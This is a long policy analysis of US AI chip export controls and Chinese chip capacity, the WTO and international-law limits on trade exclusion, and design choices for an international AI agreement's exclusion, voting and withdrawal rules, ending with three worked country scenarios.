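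Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of diversion. On 1 December 2026 he conceded to congressional investigators that some chips had reached China, according to the Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. A week earlier, BIS had put one former customer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, on its Entity List. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025.

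How much these leaks matter depends on the aim of the controls. If the United States wants to keep Chinese developers from matching American ones, a leak of 140,000 chips in a year seriously weakens the controls but does not defeat them. Even the lowest estimate would be disastrous for an agreement like MIRI's, because ten thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

### China's computing power, chips and models

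*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its list of large AI clusters and China had 15%. The list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators had reasons not to disclose what they owned. It also counted chips by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance rented did not count as Chinese. The gap between the computing power available to American and Chinese companies was probably smaller than five to one.

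China's own production of AI chips was low in 2025. Kessler told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 in the year. One failure of enforcement had let Huawei obtain enough dies from TSMC for about five times that number. The 880,000 American chips that BIS approved in six months were more than four times Kessler's figure, and each H200 was faster than Huawei's best chip of 2025.

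Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to expand production of its leading chip to about 600,000 in 2026. It may miss that target because Chinese factories lack ASML's best machines and, since December 2024, new imports of the most advanced memory. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and that this percentage would fall over the next two years because Nvidia was improving faster.

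The gap between the two countries' models, which Finke puts at about seven months, is much narrower than the gap in hardware. Chinese developers have made up for some of the shortage with better algorithms, H800s bought while they were legal, rented chips and smuggled ones. They may also have learned from the outputs of American models. The seven-month lead remained despite a lot of leakage, and nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls, or with controls that worked as intended.

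### The dispute over what the controls achieved

Supporters say that the controls have limited China's computing power and slowed its progress. Their strongest evidence is a 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of claiming to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. On this view, the controls have had modest results because the government kept leaving gaps in them.

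Critics reply that the controls are building up China's chip industry. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The Chinese government calls the American restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that he saw no need for further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips.

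Suppliers have lost sales, as critics of the controls warned, but the losses have been easier to absorb than the critics predicted. Nvidia's revenue from China rose from about $6 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $17 billion two years later, because it kept designing chips that were legal to sell there. China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13% only because sales elsewhere grew faster. By late 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect nothing from China, although it had just earned $2.4 billion there in three months from less advanced chips. A company that can sell all its good chips elsewhere loses little by refusing one customer, but it would lose much more in a slump.

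The argument about self-reliance is harder to settle. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so its ambitions cannot be a response to them. The controls may still have made private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent more willing to buy Chinese chips that they would otherwise have avoided. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two views:

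- *Prices.* If Chinese buyers pay far more than others for the same Nvidia chip, domestic chips are not yet good substitutes and the controls still bite. If the difference disappears, supporters have lost their main point.
- *Exports.* A country short of AI chips has little reason to sell them. Large Chinese sales to third countries would suggest that the shortage was over, unless Beijing was giving up chips it needed in order to win influence.
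- *Comparison with other chips.* China subsidises many kinds of chips, including ordinary ones that it can freely import. If the controls speed up self-reliance, the restricted kinds should have advanced faster since 2022 than similarly subsidised unrestricted ones.
- *Size of training runs.* If Chinese developers' largest runs fell further behind American ones after 2022, denial worked, whatever happened to chip factories.

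The H20 and H200 decisions came close to a natural experiment, because the United States offered China chips again after withholding them. If access were enough to slow China's drive for self-reliance, Chinese companies should have bought American chips in huge numbers and Huawei should have lost sales. The companies did want the chips, judging by the 3.4 million in the licence applications, but Beijing restrained them from buying. Supporters of the controls can argue that this proves China will pursue self-reliance whether or not it can buy from Nvidia. Critics can answer that Beijing only became so determined after three years of restrictions. Both explanations fit the evidence, and both imply that reopening sales now would do little to weaken that determination.

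The two sides may also be describing different periods. Controls that set China's computing power back several years in the 2020s could leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. A government would be more likely to accept that outcome if it expected the most dangerous systems soon than if it expected decades of competition.

### What reversals do to a threat

A threat to withhold chips works only if the target expects it to last. If there is a 40% chance each year that the country imposing a restriction will drop it, the restriction has only about a 22% chance of lasting three years, and a government with a two-year stock of chips might wait. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the United States blocked the H20 and then allowed it, dropped one worldwide rule, withdrew the draft of another, approved the H200, and tightened the rules on rented chips.

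Taking a 25% share of the revenue from H200 sales to China probably did further damage. If the chip is too dangerous to sell to China, the payment does not make it safer, and other governments will conclude that the restriction can be lifted for money. They may then bargain with Washington instead of meeting its conditions.

Reversing export controls makes promises of access to chips less credible, as well as threats to cut it off. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20 chips in March 2025, could not in April, and could again in July. That uncertainty gives them good reason to pay extra for a worse chip from Huawei. If an AI agreement offered China chips for joining, China would have the same reason to doubt that the supply would last.

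Pausing a ban also makes it less effective at denying access to chips, because chips sold during the pause keep running after the ban returns. If all 880,000 approved chips had arrived by the summer, the November rule would have come too late to keep them out of China.

The bills before Congress would make it harder for a president to trade away future restrictions, so the threat of restrictions would be more believable. They would also make relief harder to promise, because Congress could block the licences if a president offered China advanced chips in return for limits on AI.

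## What international law allows

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. An AI agreement could forbid its parties from training models above a limit, but a non-party that trained one would not break the agreement.

A coalition that refuses to trade with a non-compliant country restricts only its own members' conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that an American embargo against Nicaragua did not break the rule against intervening in another country's affairs, because a state may stop trading with another unless it has committed to continue. The United States still lost on the embargo, because it breached a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

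Before excluding a country, a coalition has to check what its members have already promised that country. The most important promises are usually in the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include China, Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan is also a member, as a "separate customs territory". Iran and North Korea are not members, so WTO rules don't protect them.

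### WTO rules for goods and services

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. Under Article I, a member that gives one country a trade advantage must give it to all members, immediately and without conditions. If Japan lets British companies buy AI chips without a licence, it should let Indian companies do the same. Article XI bans prohibitions and quotas on imports and exports, including those imposed through licences. An exclusion rule would normally breach both articles, so its legality depends on whether one of GATT's exceptions applies.

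The US government questioned the equal-treatment principle in *On WTO Reform* in December 2025. In a letter, a senator objected that Congress had written the principle into American law (Senate Finance Committee, 2025). The WTO rule has not changed.

One of the general exceptions in Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues explain in an appendix that WTO dispute panels judge whether a measure is necessary by considering how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much trade it restricts, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

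Article XXI, the security exception, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three circumstances, which Johnson lists in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. The action must relate to nuclear material, relate to arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A further clause allows action to meet a member's obligations under the UN Charter.

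Cloud computing and online access to AI models are services, which fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its rules are similar but looser.

| Rule | Goods (GATT) | Services (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of members | Article I | Article II |
| No bans or quotas | Article XI, for imports and exports | Article XVI, only in sectors a member has agreed to open |
| General exceptions | Article XX | Article XIV |
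| Security exception | Article XXI | Article XIV *bis* |

In 2005, in a case over online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, treated a ban on a service as a quota of zero. The United States had agreed to open its market for recreational services, and Antigua complained that American laws kept out its gambling websites. A coalition member that had agreed to open its market for computer services would likewise need an exception before it could block an outsider's AI service.

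Cutting off an outsider's access to cloud computing is probably easier to defend legally than stopping its chip deliveries, because GATS mainly protects foreign suppliers and has no general ban on export restrictions.

These rules may not apply to AI. Trager and colleagues assume they do, based on how the Appellate Body has treated other new technologies. According to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), members still disagree about how existing rules apply to digital trade. Their agreement not to charge customs duties on downloads and other electronic transmissions lapsed in March 2026, although by May 60 members had agreed to ban these duties permanently among themselves. A coalition could consider a tariff on AI downloads as a milder penalty than a trade ban, but charging it only to outsiders would still conflict with equal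 treatment.

### How panels have read the security exception

The first ruling on Article XXI came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that it alone could judge its security needs and that the panel could only note that Russia had invoked the exception.

The panel disagreed but ruled for Russia. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences were not enough. The conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified. The panel then let Russia define its own security interests, as long as it did so in good faith and the transit restrictions were not implausible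 as a way to protect them. The further an emergency is from war, the more detail a government must give about those interests.

Even a real emergency does not excuse unrelated breaches. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar, could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it saw no plausible connection between that crisis and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programmes.

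In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey over its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had said that imports threatened its national security, but the panels found that it had not acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations, according to Third World Network. Alexander (2023), in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, concludes that the rulings ended the idea of "unfettered discretion" over the security exception. Also in December 2022, another panel rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled as coming from China. That panel reserved "emergency" for a breakdown, or near breakdown, in relations between states.

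These rulings are a problem for an AI coalition because they define an emergency by relations between governments, but the danger MIRI fears most could come from a laboratory accident in a country on good terms with everyone.

### The American position and the blocked appeals body

The Office of the US Trade Representative rejected the steel rulings on the day they came out. USTR (2022) said the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO panels could not review national security issues. In January 2023 the American ambassador announced appeals, saying her country would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels", according to The Vibes' *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs*.

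The WTO's Appellate Body could not hear the appeals because the United States has blocked appointments to it, leaving it unable to work since December 2019. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States blocked appointments again on 25 September 2026. A panel report does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal "into the void" and keep its measure in place. Governments have done this 25 times, according to Mail & Guardian. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the steel cases are on hold indefinitely.

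Some members of a possible chip coalition are better protected than others from binding World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings. China, Brazil and the European Union set up an interim arrangement in 2020 for hearing appeals among themselves, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and Japan joined in 2023. If China challenged Dutch or Japanese restrictions on chipmaking machines, arbitrators under this arrangement could hear an appeal, and their ruling would bind both sides. The United States could still avoid a binding ruling on its own restrictions.

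Losing a WTO dispute would not force a government to withdraw the measure or pay for past losses. If the government kept the measure, the WTO could let the country that won impose trade restrictions worth roughly as much as the trade it was losing. A coalition that considered AI a threat to human survival would presumably accept those restrictions.

The US government wants to settle the matter by having WTO members adopt a new interpretation of the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property, which it proposed in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). If a member invoked one of these exceptions, a panel would only "note the invocation", according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). This would protect almost any exclusion rule from legal challenge, but it would protect retaliation by an excluded country just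 as well. Adopting the interpretation requires the votes of three-quarters of the members, who in practice decide by consensus. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports no progress on this or other reforms.

### China's complaint about chip controls

China began a WTO case against the American chip controls on 12 December 2022, two months after they took effect. It argued that the United States was applying the idea of national security too broadly (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*). Its claims include breaches of the GATT articles on equal treatment and export restrictions and the GATS article on domestic regulation.

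A WTO case begins with consultations between the two governments. Taiwan asked to join these talks, citing its 26% share of world semiconductor revenue in 2021. Russia also asked to join. The US government repeated in its reply to Taiwan that national security was not a matter for the WTO to settle.

A complainant can usually ask for a panel after 60 days, but China does not appear to have done so in almost four years. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending, with no entries after February 2023. No panel has therefore decided whether a government may withhold AI chips. China may see little value in a ruling that the United States could block by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. China also restricts exports of its own minerals on security grounds, and other countries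 could use a narrow reading of the security exception against it.

### Comparing a chip ban with an import ban

A coalition that stops selling AI chips to a non-party in the WTO could defend the ban under the part of the security exception that covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment. This defence is stronger if the country's armed forces use commercial data centres than if the chips would go to hospitals and shopping websites, although panels have not settled how far "indirectly" extends.

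The coalition could also argue that the ban is necessary to protect human life. Trager and colleagues think trade controls would probably pass the necessity test if they reduced the risks effectively and followed internationally agreed standards. The hardest question would be whether the coalition had a less restrictive alternative. If it could sell chips that reported their location, or rent out computing power under supervision, a panel might doubt that it needed a complete ban. The coalition would have a stronger case if the outsider had refused those offers.

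A ban on products made with uncertified AI would be harder to defend. Using an uncertified model to design a car part does not make the car more dangerous, and keeping the car out of the coalition's market would reduce the danger from uncertified AI only by putting pressure on the country that made the car. A panel could easily think of milder measures, such as blocking only AI services or asking the carmaker which model it had used. The military-supplies clause would not justify a ban on ordinary cars.

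The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim under an exception for conserving natural resources, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly by demanding that every country adopt essentially the American programme and by negotiating seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that worked equally well, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001. A country can therefore restrict imports because of how they are produced, at least if it negotiates with all the countries affected and accepts different ways of reaching the same result.

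Trager and colleagues add that WTO rules on technical standards favour measures that follow international standards, which their proposed IAIO could write. But in a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that a group that new countries could join only by invitation was not an international standards body under these rules. An IAIO might therefore qualify if it admitted every willing country, but would not if only American allies could join.

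A government's motive for restricting trade also matters. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) argues that some governments restrict chips, data and investment in ways that help their own AI industries at other countries' expense, and that this could violate the principle of non-discrimination. She considers the United States an extreme example, but American officials deny that their chip controls are meant to hold back China's economy.

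A chip ban is less open to Aaronson's criticism than an import ban, because the coalition's chipmakers lose sales. But the ban may also help the coalition's AI developers stay ahead. A panel assessing good faith would notice if officials described the policy as a way to win the AI race, or allowed chip exports in return for a share of the revenue. A coalition could answer much of the criticism by selling to any country that met published safety conditions.

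Coalition members could also ask the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 it granted one for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another to exclude stones that finance rebel groups. The waiver removed most of the legal doubt about this ban. However, a waiver formally requires the support of three-quarters of WTO members, and the WTO normally decides by consensus, so a coalition would have little hope of getting one against China. The ozone treaty's trade ban has no waiver, but no government has brought a WTO case against it.

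### What the Security Council could add

A UN Security Council order to stop trading with an outsider would also bind countries that had not joined the AI agreement and might otherwise supply the outsider. Under the UN Charter, the order would override conflicting trade treaties, and the GATT security exception explicitly covers trade restrictions imposed to comply with such an order.

The Council can impose general duties too. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required all countries, including those that had never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to control exports of materials for those weapons. A similar resolution could require every government to license sales of AI chips. The Council would first have to determine that a threat to peace exists, but it interprets this term broadly and applied it to the Ebola epidemic in 2014.

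Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions, even when they concern its own conduct. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council votes on sanctions. The Council therefore cannot impose sanctions on the United States or China, which have the strongest AI industries, or on a country that any permanent member chooses to protect. Trager and colleagues consider referral to the Council too politicised, and probably too slow for AI.

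Neither the United States nor China seems ready to use the Council in this way. When the Council discussed AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told it to share good practice instead of "establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation but rejected a "petty us-versus-them clique" in technology, according to Business Today's *Poorly managed AI poses existential risk*. At the Council's first meeting on AI, his predecessor had complained of "exclusive small clubs", according to CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023). Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, but IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one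 in charge* suggests that the Council did not take up the idea.

### Countermeasures against a party in breach

When a state breaks a treaty, the states it injures may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal. If a member of an AI agreement trained a banned model, other members could suspend their own obligations to it, for example by stopping chip deliveries that the agreement guaranteed. They could not do this to a country outside the agreement, because it has broken no obligation to them.

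The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001. The injured state must first ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its countermeasures must be proportionate, aim to restore compliance, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the other state complies. They cannot violate basic human rights or involve force. MIRI's "Protective Actions" against a data centre would therefore need another legal basis, such as self-defence or the Security Council's approval. Self-defence normally requires an armed attack, and training a dangerous model is hard to describe as one.

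International law is unclear on whether a country that has not been injured may take countermeasures on behalf of the international community. Drafters can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the penalties into the agreement, since members accept them by signing. The coalition needs no special justification to withdraw something it never promised, such as a voluntary subsidy.

Countermeasures that restrict trade may still breach WTO law. In 2006 the Appellate Body rejected Mexico's defence that its tax on certain soft drinks was meant to make the United States honour a different trade agreement. The exception for measures that enforce a WTO member's own laws does not cover measures that enforce another country's treaty obligations. An AI coalition would do better to rely on the exceptions for security or for protecting human life.

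Outsiders also face limits on retaliation. China responded to the American steel tariffs with its own, and a panel rejected its argument that WTO rules let it "rebalance" trade in this way, according to USTR. Turkey responded similarly, and USTR (2023) welcomed the panel report on Turkey's tariffs that December. Both countries had raised tariffs without waiting for the WTO's permission, so a ruling that the American measures were illegal did not make their retaliation legal.

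### Objections to secondary measures

A country clearly has authority over companies on its own territory and over its own citizens abroad. Secondary measures are more controversial because they are meant to control trade between two other countries. If the United States punishes a Malaysian company for renting chips to a Chinese one, Malaysia can object that its own law permits the deal.

The objection is weaker when the penalty takes effect at home. A government may generally decide who can use its banks, and a coalition could refuse further chips to a data centre that served an excluded country. The coalition would still need a WTO exception for that refusal, and the connection to its security would be less direct than if it refused the excluded country itself. Fining a foreign company for what it did abroad is harder to justify. To justify it, the United States often relies on an American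 element in the deal, such as a dollar payment or a chip made with American machines. Aaronson writes that the United States has "warned and even bullied" other countries over export controls, and cites a 2024 notice from three US departments reminding foreign companies of their duties under American law.

Members of an AI agreement could avoid the problem among themselves by consenting to the measures, as they would under Trager and colleagues' stronger scheme. Countries outside the agreement can respond with blocking laws, which forbid their companies to obey foreign sanctions. The European Union adopted one in 1996, after the American Helms-Burton Act let US citizens sue foreign companies that used property Cuba had confiscated. The EU also brought a WTO case but dropped it when President Clinton agreed to keep suspending that part of the act. President Trump ended the suspension in 2019.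 Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* suggested that the *Russia – Traffic in Transit* ruling could matter if anyone revived the dispute, because the United States could no longer assume that a panel would accept its security claim without question.

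## Choices in writing an exclusion rule

A coalition can defend exclusion more easily, in a WTO dispute and to its own members, if it decides in advance which countries the rule covers, who applies it and how a country can get its exclusion lifted. Most of these choices involve a trade-off between the risk of acting too late and the risk of punishing the wrong country.

### What triggers exclusion

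The simplest trigger for exclusion is failure to join the agreement. Anyone can check who has signed, so the coalition needs no inspections or intelligence gathering. The ozone treaty's trade ban works this way. But this trigger also excludes countries with no AI industry and countries that comply without joining. The ozone parties needed an exemption for countries that complied without joining.

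A coalition could instead exclude countries that fail an audit, much as FATF lists countries after an evaluation. Such a rule targets conduct, but a non-party has not agreed to admit inspectors. Drafters would probably have to treat refusing an audit as failing it, even though some governments would refuse only to protect military secrets.

The narrowest trigger for exclusion is a dangerous AI project. It affects the fewest countries but takes effect latest, and the proof may come from intelligence agencies that do not want to reveal their sources. Scher and colleagues' draft makes the case easier to prove by counting unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the coalition would not have to show what the developers intended.

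A coalition can combine these triggers. It could withhold advanced chips from every country that refuses inspection and reserve wider trade measures for countries with a dangerous project.

Any numerical limit will also go out of date. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that more actors will be able to violate an agreement if dangerous capabilities start to require less computing power. They call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". If Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit on unsupervised clusters had to fall by a factor of three each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would drop below one chip within three years. The head of the draft's technical body can tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

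### Who decides

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council can act only if the United States and China agree. A closely related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and countries elected by region hold the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and none has a veto, so eight members could find the United States or China in breach.

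The larger council would deal much better with a powerful country that cheats, but powerful countries are less likely to accept it. A consensus rule keeps them in the agreement by protecting them from its penalties, as it does in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A compromise would bar the accused country from voting on its own case and require two-thirds of the others to agree to a penalty.

Drafters can also change what happens if members cannot agree. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint would bring back UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

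Automatic measures are more credible because no government has to take the political risk of starting them, but they also penalize countries for every false alarm. If inspectors checked 150 countries a year and wrongly accused one in 50, three innocent countries would be excluded each year. A sensible rule would automatically pause new chip deliveries for a month, which does little lasting harm, and require a vote for anything more severe.

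### Escalation and third countries

Hufbauer and colleagues advise imposing sanctions at full strength from the start, but this conflicts with the legal requirement that countermeasures be proportionate. Gradual escalation fits that requirement better and leaves time to correct mistakes, but it may be too slow for AI. Four steps of 60 days each would take eight months, twice as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The coalition should therefore be able to skip steps when it has good evidence that a banned training run is under way.

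Governments also need a way to check alarming reports before they escalate. In September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Selling a country only chips with limited connections could be a milder penalty than a complete ban. Belfield suggests that members could sell these chips to countries barred from buying ordinary AI chips.

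The rule also has to cover countries that resell chips to outsiders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American export controls rely on officials being able to detect diversion through third countries and check how buyers use chips after the sale, but provide no way to do either. An exclusion rule would have the same weakness without a registry and some means of locating chips.

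The coalition could penalise the reselling company, its government or both. Penalising the company is easier to justify and gives its competitors a reason to be careful, as the American threat against foreign banks did in 2023. Penalising the government makes sense if it knowingly protects the trade, but may push a neutral country towards a rival supplier.

### Medicine and other exempt uses

Most governments would want to exempt medicine. The Security Council set a precedent in 2022 when it exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. But an exemption for AI chips would be easy to abuse. If 200 hospitals each bought 100 H100s, a government that collected them could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a day and a half. Exempting medical services that run in the coalition's own data centres would be safer, although hospitals would then depend on a foreign supplier.

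The exemption also has to be ready before the cut-off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that when the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's new models in June 2026, the company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on the more specialised model, and foreign access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July. A hospital could not safely wait that long, so a coalition would need a register of exempt users from the start.

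### How a country returns

An excluded country needs to know what will end its exclusion. A published test and a site visit, as FATF uses, make a promise of relief more believable than an offer to reconsider. Drafters can strengthen that promise by making restrictions expire unless members vote to renew them. The European Union has normally renewed its economic sanctions on Russia for six months at a time, but each renewal requires unanimity, so one sympathetic government can threaten to end them.

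Access could return in stages. A country could first rent computing power, which the coalition can withdraw again, and get chips only after a period of successful inspections.

A country that has already trained a banned model is a harder case, because nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy. If the coalition never readmits the country, it loses the chance to inspect what the country does next. If it does readmit the country, other governments may conclude that they can break the rule and recover their trade later, as they could have concluded from India's nuclear waiver. The coalition could require the country to keep its chips under supervision for longer than other members, but that would not take away what the country gained by breaking the rule.

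### When the rule should take effect

If a coalition excludes countries before it controls the main suppliers, it creates customers for the suppliers it does not control. Suppose the excluded countries spend $20 billion a year on AI chips, and a capable supplier has not joined. That supplier takes over the sales and uses some of the money to improve its chips. If the coalition later invites it to join, the supplier would have to give up $20 billion a year in sales, and it would be better able to supply the excluded countries if it refused.

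The drawback of waiting for the suppliers to join is that a country can stockpile chips in the meantime. Suppose a country normally buys 10,000 H100s a month and doubles its orders when it hears about the planned rule. If the suppliers take 18 months to join, it will have bought 360,000 chips by then, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about eight days.

A coalition can reduce both problems by starting to monitor before it starts to exclude. As soon as governments sign, they could register every chip they sell and stop buyers from exceeding their usual orders. Exclusion would begin only when enough suppliers had ratified. The ozone treaty had a similar condition, based on the ratifying countries' share of world consumption. Scher and colleagues also want intelligence agencies to estimate the number and location of existing chips before their agreement takes effect, because a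 registry of new sales would miss them.

The American-led group is still missing important suppliers. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week after the first ten countries. Even with them, the group would lack Taiwan's signature and leave out China, the supplier most likely to benefit from early exclusion.

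### Leaving the agreement

Notice periods in the treaties Finke surveys range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Finke recommends four months and MIRI recommends twelve because they worry about different risks.

Finke worries that an outsider could overtake the parties in the time it takes to build a data centre. In a study of 86 agreements, a little over a quarter of the withdrawal notice periods were shorter than four months. Finke's concern assumes, however, that the parties cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If exclusion and monitoring worked well, the parties would have much less need for a quick exit. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

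MIRI worries that a country could leave and then build dangerous AI. Its twelve-month withdrawal period gives inspectors time to make sure the country has surrendered or disabled the hardware it would need. Scher and colleagues also suggest installing hardware locks that need several countries' approval, or placing important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

A coalition could address both fears by letting its members jointly raise the training limit at short notice if an outsider is catching up, and requiring any country that wants to leave on its own to wait a year.

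Requiring a departing country to surrender all its chips and machines might discourage countries from joining. A country that never joined would lose access to new chips but could keep its old ones unless the coalition used force, while a country that joined and left would lose both. Requiring the return of only the chips and machines supplied during membership would be fairer. American nuclear cooperation agreements usually include a similar right to demand the return of supplied equipment if the buyer tests a bomb. But under this rule, a country that joined with many chips could leave with enough for a dangerous project.

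The length of the agreement also affects the threat of exclusion. Finke recommends an initial five-year term with a possible two-year extension. A country with a large stock of chips might wait for the agreement to expire.

### One rule and three countries

Suppose a coalition adopts this rule:

1. The rule takes effect when members control 90% of the world's production of AI chips.
2. Members do not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties that refuse inspection. These countries may still rent supervised computing power equal to 1,000 H100s.
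3. If there is strong evidence that a country has carried out a training run above 10^25 FLOP, members stop chip deliveries to it for 30 days.
4. A council of 15, without the accused country, can extend the ban by a two-thirds vote. It can also ban the country's AI services and penalise companies that supply it. Medical services remain exempt.
5. Restrictions end after six months of successful inspections unless two-thirds of the council votes to keep them.

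**A poor non-party.** This country has no large data centres and has not joined because it has only two officials working on technology policy. Its banks and universities can rent computing power, and reaching the training limit would take the country's entire allowance for more than nine months. It could also accept inspection, which would be quick because there is little to inspect. The rule does little harm and prevents little, since the country had no dangerous project. The rule could fail later if a foreign developer offered to build a large data centre there with chips from the 10% of production outside the coalition. The coalition would then need to offer the government something better than permission to keep renting.

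**A chip-rich holdout** refuses inspection and already owns 200,000 H100s. The rule stops it from adding chips, which will matter a great deal if it wants to match developers whose computing power keeps growing. But it can reach the training limit in about 35 hours with the chips it has. Even if a tenth of them failed each year, after three years it would still need only two days. The rule would therefore fail as denial, though it might work as coercion if the country cared more about selling AI services than about training larger models.

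The coalition could offer to buy the chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest governments do for domestic owners. At 2025 prices, this would cost about $6 billion. Members could afford that, but other countries might start buying chips in the hope of a similar offer.

**A major party in breach.** A country that makes 40% of the coalition's AI chips has secretly trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. The other members stop delivering chips to it, but it can use its own. It then threatens to stop supplying them with chips. Of the 14 council members that can vote, five depend on its chips and oppose extending the ban. The other nine support it, one vote short of two-thirds.

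Drafters could reverse the vote, so that the ban continued unless ten members opposed it. But the five dependent countries would still have to enforce a ban they had voted against. If the supplier left, the coalition's share of world production would fall from 90% to 54%, and the supplier could start selling to the holdout. The rule would then be much weaker against every other outsider.

The members might still have some power over the supplier if it needed their machines or spare parts, but shortages could take months or years to hurt it. The members could build other factories in advance so that no member was indispensable, but this would be very expensive and create more factories to inspect. Remote off switches installed before the breach would act faster, if the supplier had agreed to them. Without such controls, Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.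 They might also comply for fear that the other parties would resume training, and exclusion adds little to either reason.

### The fairness objection

Many countries that never took part in the AI race would face rules written by the countries that did. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China could agree between themselves to amend the agreement for everyone else, while other parties could only recommend changes. The technical body would have to give all its information to both countries, but would have no similar duty to the countries it inspected.

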